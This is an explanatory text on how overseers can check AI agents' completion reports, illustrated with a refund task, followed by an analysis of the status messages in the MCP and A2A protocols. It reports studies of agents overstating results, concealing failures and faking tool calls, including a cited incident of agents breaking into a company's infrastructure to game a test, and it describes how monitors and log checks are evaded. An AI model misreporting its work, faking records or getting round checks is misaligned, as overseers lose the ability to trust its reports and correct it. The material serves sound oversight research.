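A runtime can easily confirm that no tool returned an error, but this doesn't show that the task is complete. The agent may have missed a call it needed to make. The check also relies on the provider's immediate replies, and a provider can answer "accepted" to a refund request and refuse it an hour later.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 339 false or unsupported claims from real software projects. In each case a developer had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. About 69% of the claims overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside genuine edits and successful tests. Three of the cases show what the reports were missing:

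- An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to a different repository from the one the developer needed.
- An agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it described the previous version, and the new one hadn't started.
- An agent reduced the output of a code checker to one line, which gave the number of files checked, and reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run, not that it had found no errors.

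The first report should have named the repository, and the second should have named the version. In the third case, quoting the line would have let the developer see how little it proved. Yang and colleagues recommend that a completion claim also list what remains unchecked, but they haven't tested whether this changes what developers do with the reports.

### Matching claims to the log

The easiest check is to compare each claim with the runtime's log of tool calls. If the agent says it confirmed every refund in the ledger, the log should contain a read of the ledger after the last payment.

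Even simple rules can work. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that look up values in technical datasheets. One rule flagged runs where the agent never opened the relevant part of the document, and another flagged runs where it never cross-checked the value. Neither rule depended on the answer itself. Together they caught all 50 planted failures, with no false alarms in 207 other runs. But both rules test only whether the agent used the tools, so an agent that consults the wrong datasheet passes. Similarly, in the refund task, a log entry showing that the agent read a ledger could refer to yesterday's ledger.

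A lenient rule can also miss shallow work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that in 17.8% of the file-review runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

Some systems make the log harder to misquote. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, has the runtime sign a record of each tool call with a secret key that the model doesn't have. The record includes facts such as the number of results, so a program can detect the mismatch if the model reports five emails when the tool returned three. Basu reports that, in a test with 1,200 planted errors and 600 clean responses, the system caught 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses, and added a delay of 12 milliseconds. (The separate detection rates for the six equally common kinds of error average only 87%.) Basu calls the signed records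 receipts, but the agent's own runtime issues them. If a tool returns wrong data, the record of that data is still valid.

Genuine evidence can also be attached to the wrong claim. For example, a report might cite customer 13's ledger entry as evidence that customer 30 has a refund. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Actions with Receipts* by computing one hash over the claim, the passage that supports it and the steps that led to it. Their system detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap one of these parts. When the evidence and the log were separate records, the check caught only 18% of the claims the experimenters had moved to the wrong place.

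The hash doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim. In another test by Hu and colleagues, a simple word comparison accepted all 16 claims that were written to resemble their evidence but didn't follow from it. A stricter check, tested on different examples, still accepted 7% of unsupported claims.

Checking a free-prose report against the log usually requires a model. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra the agent's report, the log and a guide to common kinds of false claim. Across 2,356 claims, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given only a plain request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. These results are more encouraging than those in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, where confident language misled the model judges. FaithDetector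 uses a newer model and has a narrower task, since it compares individual claims with records.

The value of an alarm depends on how common false claims are. FaithDetector's figures imply that about one claim in five in its test was unfaithful. If only one in 20 were, the same error rates would make about a third of its alarms false. But only 0.7% of the claims it didn't flag would be false, compared with 5% of all claims.

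People can do the matching too, but long logs are tedious to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that draws a graph linking each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. A model decides which items to connect, so a careful reviewer still has to open the original records.

All of these methods rely on the log being complete and accurate. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the coding agent SWE-agent, run unmodified, left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs. When the model requested several calls at once, the runtime refused them all and recorded neither the request nor the refusal.

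A common protection for logs is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so later changes can be detected. Dai and colleagues gave a runtime such a chain and made the runtime write false records in 28 runs. The chain passed verification every time, because nobody had changed the records after the runtime wrote them.

### Reading the state back

A stronger check looks for the result in the system the task was meant to change. For the refunds, this means querying the payment ledger. The query catches duplicate payments, wrong amounts, and refunds that the provider accepted but later refused, regardless of what the agent's log contains. It requires permission to read the ledger, and a wait if new entries take time to appear.

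Checking a claim works only if the system keeps a record of the relevant fact. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied false claims in a simulated market where agents trade with one another. Reading the ledger could have settled all 137 false claims about payments. But the inventory tools showed only current totals, not past movements, so comparing inventory snapshots from before and after could clearly settle only four of the 70 false claims about product transfers.

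The same study shows why the agent shouldn't be the only one to read the ledger. In 73% of the false payment claims, the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. A program should therefore compare the ledger with the list and put the result in the report, without asking the model to restate it.

Which record the program reads also matters. Suppose the shop's order database has a "refunded" box that the agent ticks after each payment. Reading that box shows only that the agent ticked it.

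### Receipts signed by the other system

If the runtime reads the ledger, the manager still has to trust the runtime to pass on the result unchanged. With a receipt signed by the payment provider, the manager doesn't need that trust, because neither the agent nor the runtime can alter the receipt without invalidating the signature.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello that works this way:

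1. The agent calls a service and presents an authorisation token, which contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
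5. The owner looks up the receipts for that token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

Signed receipts take little computing time or storage. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log. Each receipt is under half a kilobyte.

Missing receipts are a bigger problem. A log can omit ten of twenty receipts, and the ten it returns will still pass every check. This matters more for refunds that nobody asked for, because the manager has no reason to expect those receipts. For the refunds on the list, the manager expects 39 receipts and will notice if there are only 38. The provider could also sign a false receipt, and even a true one describes only what the provider knew when it signed.

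The main obstacle is that services have little reason to issue such receipts. Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero. For now, the manager's closest substitute is the provider's reference number. It proves nothing by itself, but the manager can use it to look up the refund.

### A second observer

The most independent check uses an observer that doesn't rely on the agent's side for access or records. The observer can be a program with its own login to the payment ledger, or a gateway that logs every request to the provider.

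Zhao and colleagues give a short proof that an independent record is necessary. Suppose the agent's side writes all the records and could leave something out. A history in which every action followed the rules would then have the same records as one with an additional, unrecorded action that broke them, so no reliable method can use the records to conclude that the agent followed the rules. Signing the records doesn't help, because the signatures would be valid in both histories.

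Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. One customer without a refund refutes "all 39 are paid", but supporting that claim takes evidence about every customer.

To test a second observer on coding agents, Dai and colleagues separately recorded all traffic between the runtime and the model, and every process that ran, then compared this record with the runtime's own. Anything missing from the runtime's record was an omission, and anything found only there was a fabrication or a change. With rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In another set of runs, the best model that had only the runtime's record detected about half of the alterations.

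A model that had access to the rules got 35 false entries past the comparison by reusing genuine sentences from the same record, until a one-line change stopped this. In a harder test, the runtime reported to the model that a failed software test had passed, and the false result also appeared in the separate record of model traffic. The record of processes still contained the correct exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, which revealed the false result in all 11 runs in which the test had failed.

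None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the runtime. If a shop already has a gateway that holds its payment credentials, it can add such a record for refunds fairly easily by having the gateway log every request it forwards. That log will also show refunds to people who weren't on the list. Someone other than the agent's operator should be able to read the log, and the agent must not have permission to write to it.

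### Monitoring the model's internal state

Another approach is to look for signs inside the model that its report will be misleading. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with a probe, a simple statistical classifier applied to the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The probe combines the model's internal state at the first step, the last few steps and the final report to estimate the risk that the report will claim success for a task the agent didn't complete as required.

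Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe on 3,210 runs from three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The agent concealed a failure in 940 of those runs. Many of the tasks came from Guo and colleagues' study of concealed obstacles, such as broken file readers. The probe's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.79 to 0.80. The best model judges scored 0.70 to 0.77, even though they could read the agent's files and actions.

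The probe can also run while the agent works. When the estimated risk exceeds 50%, MCAIR interrupts the agent and prompts it to check its progress against what it has obtained. It does the same before the agent sends its final report. The table shows the share of misleading reports without and with MCAIR.

| Instruction to the agent | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the task and don't give up easily | 57.9% → 18.4% | 80.9% → 19.7% |
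| Neutral | 57.9% → 19.3% | 73.6% → 16.4% |
| Report failures and limitations | 37.7% → 14.0% | 33.1% → 9.8% |

The average drop was 40.6 percentage points. Asking for honesty also helped, and combining the two worked best, but 10–14% of reports were still misleading. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the probe, since telling every agent to review its work might have helped too. The probe may also partly detect that a task is going badly, rather than that the agent will hide it.

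The manager probably can't use MCAIR, because companies that sell access to a model don't usually expose its internal state. The companies could run such a probe themselves, but Xu and colleagues tested MCAIR only on models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried training models to admit their shortcomings (Joglekar et al., 2025, as summarised in *Split Personality Training*, 2026). After its main answer, the model writes a confession, and training rewards the confession's honesty separately from how well the model did the task. In principle, an agent that skipped three customers can then admit it without lowering its task score. *Split Personality Training* reports that the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour.

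This addresses a likely cause of false reports, which is that graders reward work that looks finished. An ordinary follow-up question doesn't change that incentive.

The confession training changes the same model that does the work, so it could make the model worse at its tasks. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by giving the model a small add-on for honest reporting, which stays switched off during the main task.

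Researchers have also trained models to confess when asked. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used 770 short dialogues in which the model answers a school-level factual question, correctly or incorrectly, and then answers truthfully when asked whether it was right. *Split Personality Training* reports that models trained this way also became more likely to admit hidden objectives. Still, admitting a wrong quiz answer is very different from listing the files an agent didn't open.

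A confession is still a statement by the model, and a model can't confess an error it hasn't noticed. If the provider replied "accepted" and then refused the refund, an honest agent may have nothing to confess. Confessions are therefore most useful for deciding what to check first. If the agent admits that it didn't verify customer 33, someone should start there. Someone should still check the ledger even if the agent reports no problems.

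### How many claims to check

Checking every claim can be expensive when a person has to do it. Suppose an agent makes thousands of completion claims a month and 5% are false. A randomly chosen claim is true with probability 0.95, so the chance that *n* random checks find at least one false claim is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For *n* = 59, this is 1 − 0.0485, or about 95%. The number of checks needed rises quickly as false claims become rarer:

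| Share of claims that are false | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim is roughly three divided by the share of claims that are false. If 59 random checks find nothing wrong, the overseer can be fairly confident that fewer than about 5% of the claims are false, though some may still be false.

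These figures assume that the check never misses a false claim. If it catches only 80% of them, the required number of checks rises from 59 to 74. The sample must also be random, and the agent shouldn't know in advance which claims are in it. Checking 59 claims in a row could miss false claims that cluster around an outage on another day.

Sampling helps an overseer decide how far to trust an agent, or whether a new version reports more accurately than the old one. It doesn't correct the claims that nobody checked. If 500 of 10,000 claims are false, checking 59 at random will find about three of them and leave about 497 undetected.

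So the choice depends on the harm from each false claim. Checking a claim is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the claim is false, *h* is the harm that the check would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose an agent labels support messages by topic, a wrong label costs the shop 10 cents, and a check takes 50 cents of somebody's time. Even if 5% of the labels are wrong, checking one prevents only half a cent of harm on average, so a sample is enough.

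Suppose an agent reports that a backup is complete, and the shop is about to delete the originals. If losing them would cost $100,000, a 0.1% chance that the report is false justifies spending up to $100 to check it. The overseer should check every claim that could cause serious, irreversible harm if it were false.

Sampling also saves little work on short lists. If one of the 39 refunds is missing, checking ten at random finds it only 26% of the time. The manager would need to check 38 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so they may as well check all 39.

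### What the checks can't detect

These checks can't catch a badly specified end condition, because they all compare the result with what the manager asked for. If the manager's list contains $15.20 for a customer who was overcharged $51.20, the ledger, the receipt and the second observer will all confirm the wrong amount. An end condition can also leave out how the agent should do the work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* distinguishes false successes from "corrupt successes", in which the final state is right but the agent did something wrong along the way. For example, the refund agent could email all the customers before paying them and still meet the end condition by 15:00.

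Agents can alter the evidence used to check their claims, and this has happened outside the laboratory. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites METR's analysis of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. An overseer who checked the agents' claims against those transcripts could have confirmed things that never happened.

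Some effects show only later. An email can bounce after four days, and a bank can send back a refund made to a closed account. A check at 15:00 can't detect either, so the manager needs to schedule a later one.

A checker can miss an agent's errors if it shares them. If the agent works from a list that was cut off after customer 37, a checker that uses the same list will find nothing missing. This problem is most likely when an agent tests its own work. The benchmark collection *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) has a category for runs in which the agent's own check passed but the independent verifier gave the work a score of zero. Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. A program that counts ledger entries is less likely to repeat the agent's errors, provided it starts from the manager's original list.

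### Checking the forty refunds

The manager's program starts with the manager's own copy of the list and removes customer 12. At 15:02 it downloads every refund the shop has issued since nine o'clock, using a read-only login that the agent doesn't have. Downloading only the refunds for listed customers would be quicker but could miss a payment to somebody else. The program then checks that each of the 39 customers has exactly one refund of the right amount, that the total is $597.45, and that the only other refund is the reversed one for customer 12.

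Suppose the program finds 36 refunds in the ledger, with none for customers 22, 27 and 33, although the agent's report lists all three as done. This is enough to refute the report but doesn't show what went wrong, so the program reads the runtime's log. The log shows that the provider answered "accepted" for customers 22 and 27 and later refused both refunds, while customer 33's request never left the runtime. The mail server's log shows that all three customers received an email about their refund. The agent had promised to send each email only after seeing the refund in the ledger, so it broke that promise too.

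The manager can't check the emails as thoroughly as the payments. The mail server's log shows whether it accepted one message for each customer, and the program can compare the amount in each message with the ledger. But no system records whether a customer has read the email. Some senders include a hidden image and count how often it loads, but a mail program can load images automatically, and many people block them. A reply is good evidence that somebody read the message, but the lack of one isn't evidence either way. The end condition therefore requires the mail server to accept the emails but doesn't require customers to read them.

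By 15:40 the agent has resolved the two refusals with the provider and paid all three customers. The manager's program runs the whole check again, since the agent could have made a new mistake while fixing the old ones, and writes:

> Task R-0412 met its end condition at 15:40 on Monday for the 39 customers on the list as changed at 9:17. I read the provider's ledger with the shop's login. It shows exactly one refund of the listed amount for each customer, $597.45 in total. The only other refund since 9:00 was to customer 12, and the provider reversed it. The mail server's log shows one accepted email to each of the 39 customers. I have not checked whether the emails arrived, and I cannot check whether anybody read them. I will look for bounced emails and returned refunds next Monday.

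## What the status messages of two agent protocols, MCP and A2A, guarantee

So far, the shop has designed its own messages. Many developers prefer a published protocol, because their software can then work with tools and agents that other people built. Two such protocols, MCP and A2A, define status messages for long tasks.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. The agent's runtime is the client, and the program that offers the tools is the server. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and later handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. According to Model Context Protocol's *mcp roadmap* (2026), core maintainers set MCP's direction with other maintainers and working groups. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026.

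Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another. Google introduced it in 2025 and passed it to the Linux Foundation the same year. Its current major version is 1.0. One goal in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* is to let agents work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. The delegating agent therefore depends heavily on the messages the other agent sends back.

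In the refund task, the manager's program could use A2A to assign the list to the agent, and the agent could use MCP to reach the payment provider. The manager would see only the A2A status, which could be wrong if the agent misread an MCP status.

### How an MCP task starts

By default, an MCP client sends a tool call and waits for the result. This works for a quick lookup, but a job that takes an hour can outlast the connection. *Tasks* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), which proposed adding tasks to MCP, points out that if updates stop, the client can't distinguish a server that is still busy from one that has lost the request. With a task, the server replies at once with a handle containing an identifier, a status, a time limit and usually a suggested interval between status queries. The client then uses the identifier to query the status until the task ends.

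Tasks first appeared in MCP's November 2025 specification as an experimental feature. The July 2026 version moved them into an official extension, which clients and servers need not support. *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) sets out the extension's rules and the reasons for them.

Suppose the payment provider's MCP server offers a tool that pays a list of refunds, and the runtime sends it all 40. The server may return a handle only once it has created the task durably, meaning that a status query for the task's identifier will find it. A server that needs time to copy new data to all its machines must wait before it replies. Otherwise, a client that got "task not found" couldn't tell whether the server had lost the task or hadn't finished creating it. Waiting can slow the first reply, but it makes clients simpler to write.

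"Durably" here does not guarantee that a task's record will survive a crash. A server that keeps its tasks only in memory can answer every query until it crashes. MCP's official C# library included a task store of this kind for the earlier version, and according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a crash or restart erases all its task records and ends any work in progress. The November specification deliberately left open how to achieve durability, according to the abstract of a talk at the MCP Dev Summit (2026). So a handle amounts to full acceptance only if the server's operator has also chosen storage that survives a crash.

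### Working and waiting for input

An MCP task normally starts with the status *working*, even if it is still in a queue. Bansal and Chang's proposal had a separate status for queued tasks, *submitted*, but the published versions of MCP don't have one. *Working* can therefore mean that the server has paid 30 refunds or that it hasn't read the list yet.

The reply to a status query also includes the time of the last update and, optionally, a free-text message. A server could keep returning "working" from its database after the process that pays the refunds has crashed. Regular replies therefore show only that the server is running and still has the record, much as heartbeats show that a runtime is running.

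*Input required* means that the server needs something from the client before it can continue, such as approval for an unusually large refund. The server includes the question in its reply to every status query until it gets an answer. An earlier draft let the client send its answer inside the next status query, so repeating that query after a lost reply could submit the answer twice. Chang and McCaffrey gave answers their own type of message, so the client can safely repeat a status query. Each question also has a key that the server may not reuse, so the server can ignore a second answer to the same question.

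### Completed and failed

An MCP tool reports its own errors through a flag called "isError" in its result. The provider's tool might set the flag and explain that the account doesn't have enough money. MCP has changed the status of such a task twice:

- In Bansal and Chang's October 2025 proposal, the task counted as *completed*.
- In the November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), it counted as *failed*.
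- In the July 2026 version, it counts as *completed* again, as Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, confirms.

One of Chang and McCaffrey's examples is a task with the status "completed" and the result "Failed to process request: invalid input".

MCP's task statuses are meant to separate errors in the protocol from errors in the work. In the current version, *failed* means that the request ended in a JSON-RPC error (JSON-RPC is the format of MCP's requests and replies). Any other outcome, including a tool's own error, counts as *completed*. This helps developers because a tool's result looks the same whether the server returns it immediately or an hour later. A library can poll in the background and return the final result, and existing code for handling tool errors still works.

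For an overseer, though, "completed" is misleading. A dashboard that shows only task statuses would display it for a list of refunds that the provider had refused, so the runtime has to read the result as well.

The November rule, though, could lead the runtime to repeat a task that mostly succeeded. If the provider pays 37 refunds and refuses three, its tool might reasonably set the error flag. The status would then be "failed", and the runtime might resend the whole list.

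In the current version, "failed" still doesn't mean that nothing happened. Chang and McCaffrey give the example of a task that failed because it exceeded a limit on the number of requests. A server could hit such a limit after paying 20 refunds, so this status guarantees less than FIPA's *failure* message.

### Cancelling an MCP task

In the November version, a server had to mark a task as *cancelled* before it replied to the cancellation request, and the task had to keep that status even if the work continued to the end. A manager could therefore read "cancelled" even though all 40 customers had been paid.

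The July version describes this more accurately. The server must acknowledge the request with an empty reply, but it decides whether and when to stop. The status may stay at "working" for a while, and may end as "completed" if the work finishes first. Chang and McCaffrey explain that in many systems a separate process does the work, so the server often can't determine, when it replies, whether that process will stop. A status in the reply would usually just repeat what the next status query would show.

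So the acknowledgement means only that the server received the request, which isn't enough for a colleague to take over the refunds. Even the final status "cancelled" doesn't show how many refunds the server had already paid, so the colleague should still read the ledger.

The specification also lets a client delete its records of a task as soon as it sends a cancellation, without checking the status again. This is fine for a web search that nobody needs any more, but a client that has started payments should keep its records and continue checking the status.

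### The time limit

An MCP server normally sets a time limit for each task, counted from the task's creation. Once the limit passes, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it. Because of the limit, servers do not have to store results indefinitely, and clients know when they can stop waiting.

Bansal and Chang's proposal counted the time from the end of the task instead. Under the specification's rule, if the limit is an hour and the refunds take 50 minutes, the runtime has ten minutes to collect the result. If it is offline then, it may later find the task marked as failed even though the provider paid every refund. It may also get "task not found", which the specification allows for an expired task.

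When an MCP task reaches this limit, the server no longer has to keep the task's record. Unlike the manager's noon deadline, the limit doesn't require anyone to report, and servers can choose whether to push status updates to clients. A runtime should therefore save each result in its own durable record as soon as it arrives, and set its own timer to go off well before the limit.

### If the first reply is lost

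The server creates the task's identifier and sends it in its first reply. If the network loses that reply, the client has no confirmation that the task exists and no identifier to look it up with.

Bansal and Chang anticipated this and wanted the client to create the identifier, which would have worked much like an idempotency key. After a timeout, the client could send the same request with the same identifier, and a server that already had the task would return an error instead of starting again. But this wasn't reliable, because their draft allowed but did not require servers to check for duplicates. Their design also required a server built on an existing job system to store which client identifier belonged to which job.

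In the November specification, the server created the identifier instead. A client that had lost the identifier could still ask for a list of its tasks, if the server supported this. According to a talk summarised in AI Engineer (2026), the list had no filter, so a client might have to search through a great many entries to find one task.

The July version removed the list as well. MCP no longer has sessions, so a server often can't tell which tasks belong to which client, and a list could reveal one client's tasks to another.

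According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a broken response stream loses the request, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new identifier. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server must treat a request as cancelled if its response stream closes, and should stop work on it as soon as practical. But the provider may already have paid some refunds by then. And if the server had already created the task and sent the handle, it may treat the original request as finished and let the task continue. The repeated request would then create a second task, which could pay all 40 customers again.

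So the current version doesn't solve the problem of a lost first reply, and a client has fewer ways to recover than before without the list. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes US National Security Agency guidance that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

The tool's developer can add an idempotency key to the tool's ordinary arguments, so that a repeated request returns the handle of the existing task. This works only for tools whose developers added such a key, and a runtime has no standard way to identify those tools.

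### The A2A states

A2A has a few more states than MCP. Reference documentation for version 1, Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, defines them as follows:

- *Submitted*: the agent's side has acknowledged the task.
- *Working*: the agent is processing it.
- *Input required* and *auth required*: the agent has paused because it needs more information or authentication.
- *Completed*: the task has finished successfully.
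- *Failed*: the task has finished with an error.
- *Canceled*: somebody cancelled the task before it was complete.
- *Rejected*: the agent has decided not to perform the task.

Separating "submitted" from "working" lets a manager tell a queued task from one that an agent has started. But the definition of "submitted" doesn't mention durable storage, so that status alone guarantees less than an SMTP server's 250 reply. "Auth required" also suits the refund task, because if the agent's credentials expire at ten o'clock, it can pause and ask for new ones instead of failing.

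In A2A, an agent may reject a task when it first receives it, or later, if it finds that it can't or won't continue. This is useful because an agent may discover a problem only after it has started. But suppose the agent pays 16 refunds, decides that the next one breaks the shop's rules, and rejects the task. If a manager takes "rejected" to mean "nothing happened" and hands the list to a colleague, the colleague will pay those 16 customers again. A2A has no separate state to guarantee that a rejected task had no effects.

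In A2A, *completed*, *failed*, *canceled* and *rejected* are terminal states, so a task can't leave them. This gives the client a final answer that it can store and act on, but nobody can correct that answer if it's false. In the refund task, the agent reported completion at 15:00 with three refunds missing and fixed them by 15:40. Under A2A, the original task would have stayed "completed", and the repair would have been a new task. A message can list earlier tasks that it refers to, so the manager's program could still link the two. MCP's terminal states are permanent too.

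### Blocking calls and repeated messages in A2A

When a client sends a task to an A2A agent, the call blocks by default, meaning the agent's side must not reply until the task reaches a terminal state or pauses for input or authentication. This keeps short tasks simple, since the client sends one message and gets one answer. For the refunds, the manager's program would assign the task at 09:00 and get no acceptance. The first reply might come at 15:00, or never if the connection broke. A client can avoid this by setting the "return_immediately" option, and probably should for any task that takes more than a minute or so.

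An A2A server also creates the task's identifier, so a client that doesn't receive the first reply won't have it. Recovery is easier than in MCP because A2A still lets clients list tasks and filter them by state, time of last status and conversation. A client can put its own conversation identifier on the first message and, if the server accepts it, use it to search for the task after a timeout. If the search finds nothing, the message may still be on its way, so sending it again isn't necessarily safe.

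The sender also gives every A2A message a unique identifier. A server could use this to recognise a repeated message and return the existing task, but Google Cloud's reference doesn't require it to. A manager's program can't rely on the server to do so unless the agent's operator has promised it.

An agent can also push updates to a web address that the client provides, and the same update may arrive more than once. An A2A status update contains the task's identifier, its state and possibly a timestamp, but no number of its own that would let the client recognize a repeat. Reading a status such as "completed" twice does little harm.

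Repeated updates can cause errors in a task's output, which A2A calls an artifact. An update can contain a new piece of an artifact and tell the client to append it to what it already has. If a piece arrives twice, customers 11 to 15 may appear twice in the manager's report. The client can avoid this by fetching the whole task again at the end and replacing the copy it assembled.

### The two protocols compared

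The table compares both protocols with the terms used for the refund task.

| What the overseer needs to know | MCP Tasks (July 2026) | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | A handle, which the server returns only once a query will find the task. The record may not survive a server crash. | "Submitted", with no mention of durable storage |
| Attempted | "Working", which can include time in a queue | "Working", for the task as a whole and not for each effect |
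| Partly completed | No state. The server can describe it in a status message or the result. | No state. The agent can describe it in a message or an artifact. |
| Unknown outcome | No state | No state for an effect in doubt |
| Completed, with evidence | "Completed" with a result, which may be an error. No evidence required. | "Completed", which means success according to the agent. No evidence required. |
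| A report by a deadline | No duty to report. After the time limit, the server may delete the task. | No duty to report |

Both protocols came close to having a state for unknown outcomes. Bansal and Chang's proposal for MCP had a status called *unknown*, for when a server couldn't determine a task's actual state. But the status was terminal, so a server that used it for customer 17's refund couldn't have changed it to "completed" once the provider confirmed the payment. The published versions dropped this status. A2A has a value called "unspecified" for a task in an unknown or indeterminate state, but it describes the task and not its effects. It is also the default in the data format A2A uses when a sender hasn't set a state, so a program that receives it can't tell whether a payment is in doubt or the field was left empty.

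Both protocols also give each task a single status, although several can be true at once. At noon, the refund agent was waiting for the provider to come back and also needed the manager to decide whether to send customer 12 a correction. In A2A, "working" and "input required" would both have been accurate, but the agent would have had to choose one. With "working", a manager who looks only at the status would miss the question, while "input required" would suggest that the refunds couldn't continue without an answer.

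### Should the protocols do more?

There is a good case for keeping the guarantees of status messages small, because the same protocol has to work for a weather lookup, a video conversion and a list of refunds. Only the application knows what "partly completed" means for each of these, or what would count as evidence. The end-to-end argument applies again here, since a status from the protocol can't replace checking the ledger for the refunds.

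Extra features can also make a protocol harder to use correctly. In the November version of MCP, a client had to check whether the server supported tasks and then whether each tool did, which Chang and McCaffrey describe as confusing and easy to get wrong. The July version replaced these checks with a single declaration. The charter of one MCP group similarly limits the group's work to how systems interact and excludes how servers work internally.

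This argument seems convincing for partial completion. A status of "partly completed" would be little use without a list of the refunds that were issued, and both protocols can already carry that list. An MCP tool can return it as structured data in its result, and an A2A agent can put it in an artifact.

The case is weaker for unknown outcomes. A general-purpose runtime often has to select its next step without being able to interpret the application's data. If the status is "failed", it may reasonably retry the task. A standard field stating that the task may already have had effects would signal that the runtime should check first, and would have the same meaning for a refund as for a booking. Without such a field, each developer has to invent one, and a runtime that doesn't support it will miss the warning.

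It is even clearer that the protocol should handle the lost first reply. Before a client sends a request, it needs a guarantee that the server will recognise a repeat, and a convention that only some tools follow can't provide one. Bansal and Chang's original design would have come close to providing it if the duplicate check had been compulsory.

MCP may still change in this direction. In March 2026, the *2026 mcp roadmap* named two gaps that early users had found in the tasks feature: what should happen when a task fails temporarily, and how long servers should keep results. The July version clarified what a server may do after the time limit but added no general rule for retries. The maintainers plan to develop tasks further before moving them into the main specification, and one MCP working group's success criteria require that the ambiguities blocking that move are resolved or explicitly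 ruled on.

Developers don't have to wait for this, because both protocols allow extensions. An A2A agent can declare an extension as required, which means that clients must understand and follow it. The shop could define one in which every task has a client-made key, a reporting deadline and a separate status for each refund and email. The extension would work only between agents and clients that support it, which is much easier to arrange for a shop that controls both than for one that hires an outside agent.
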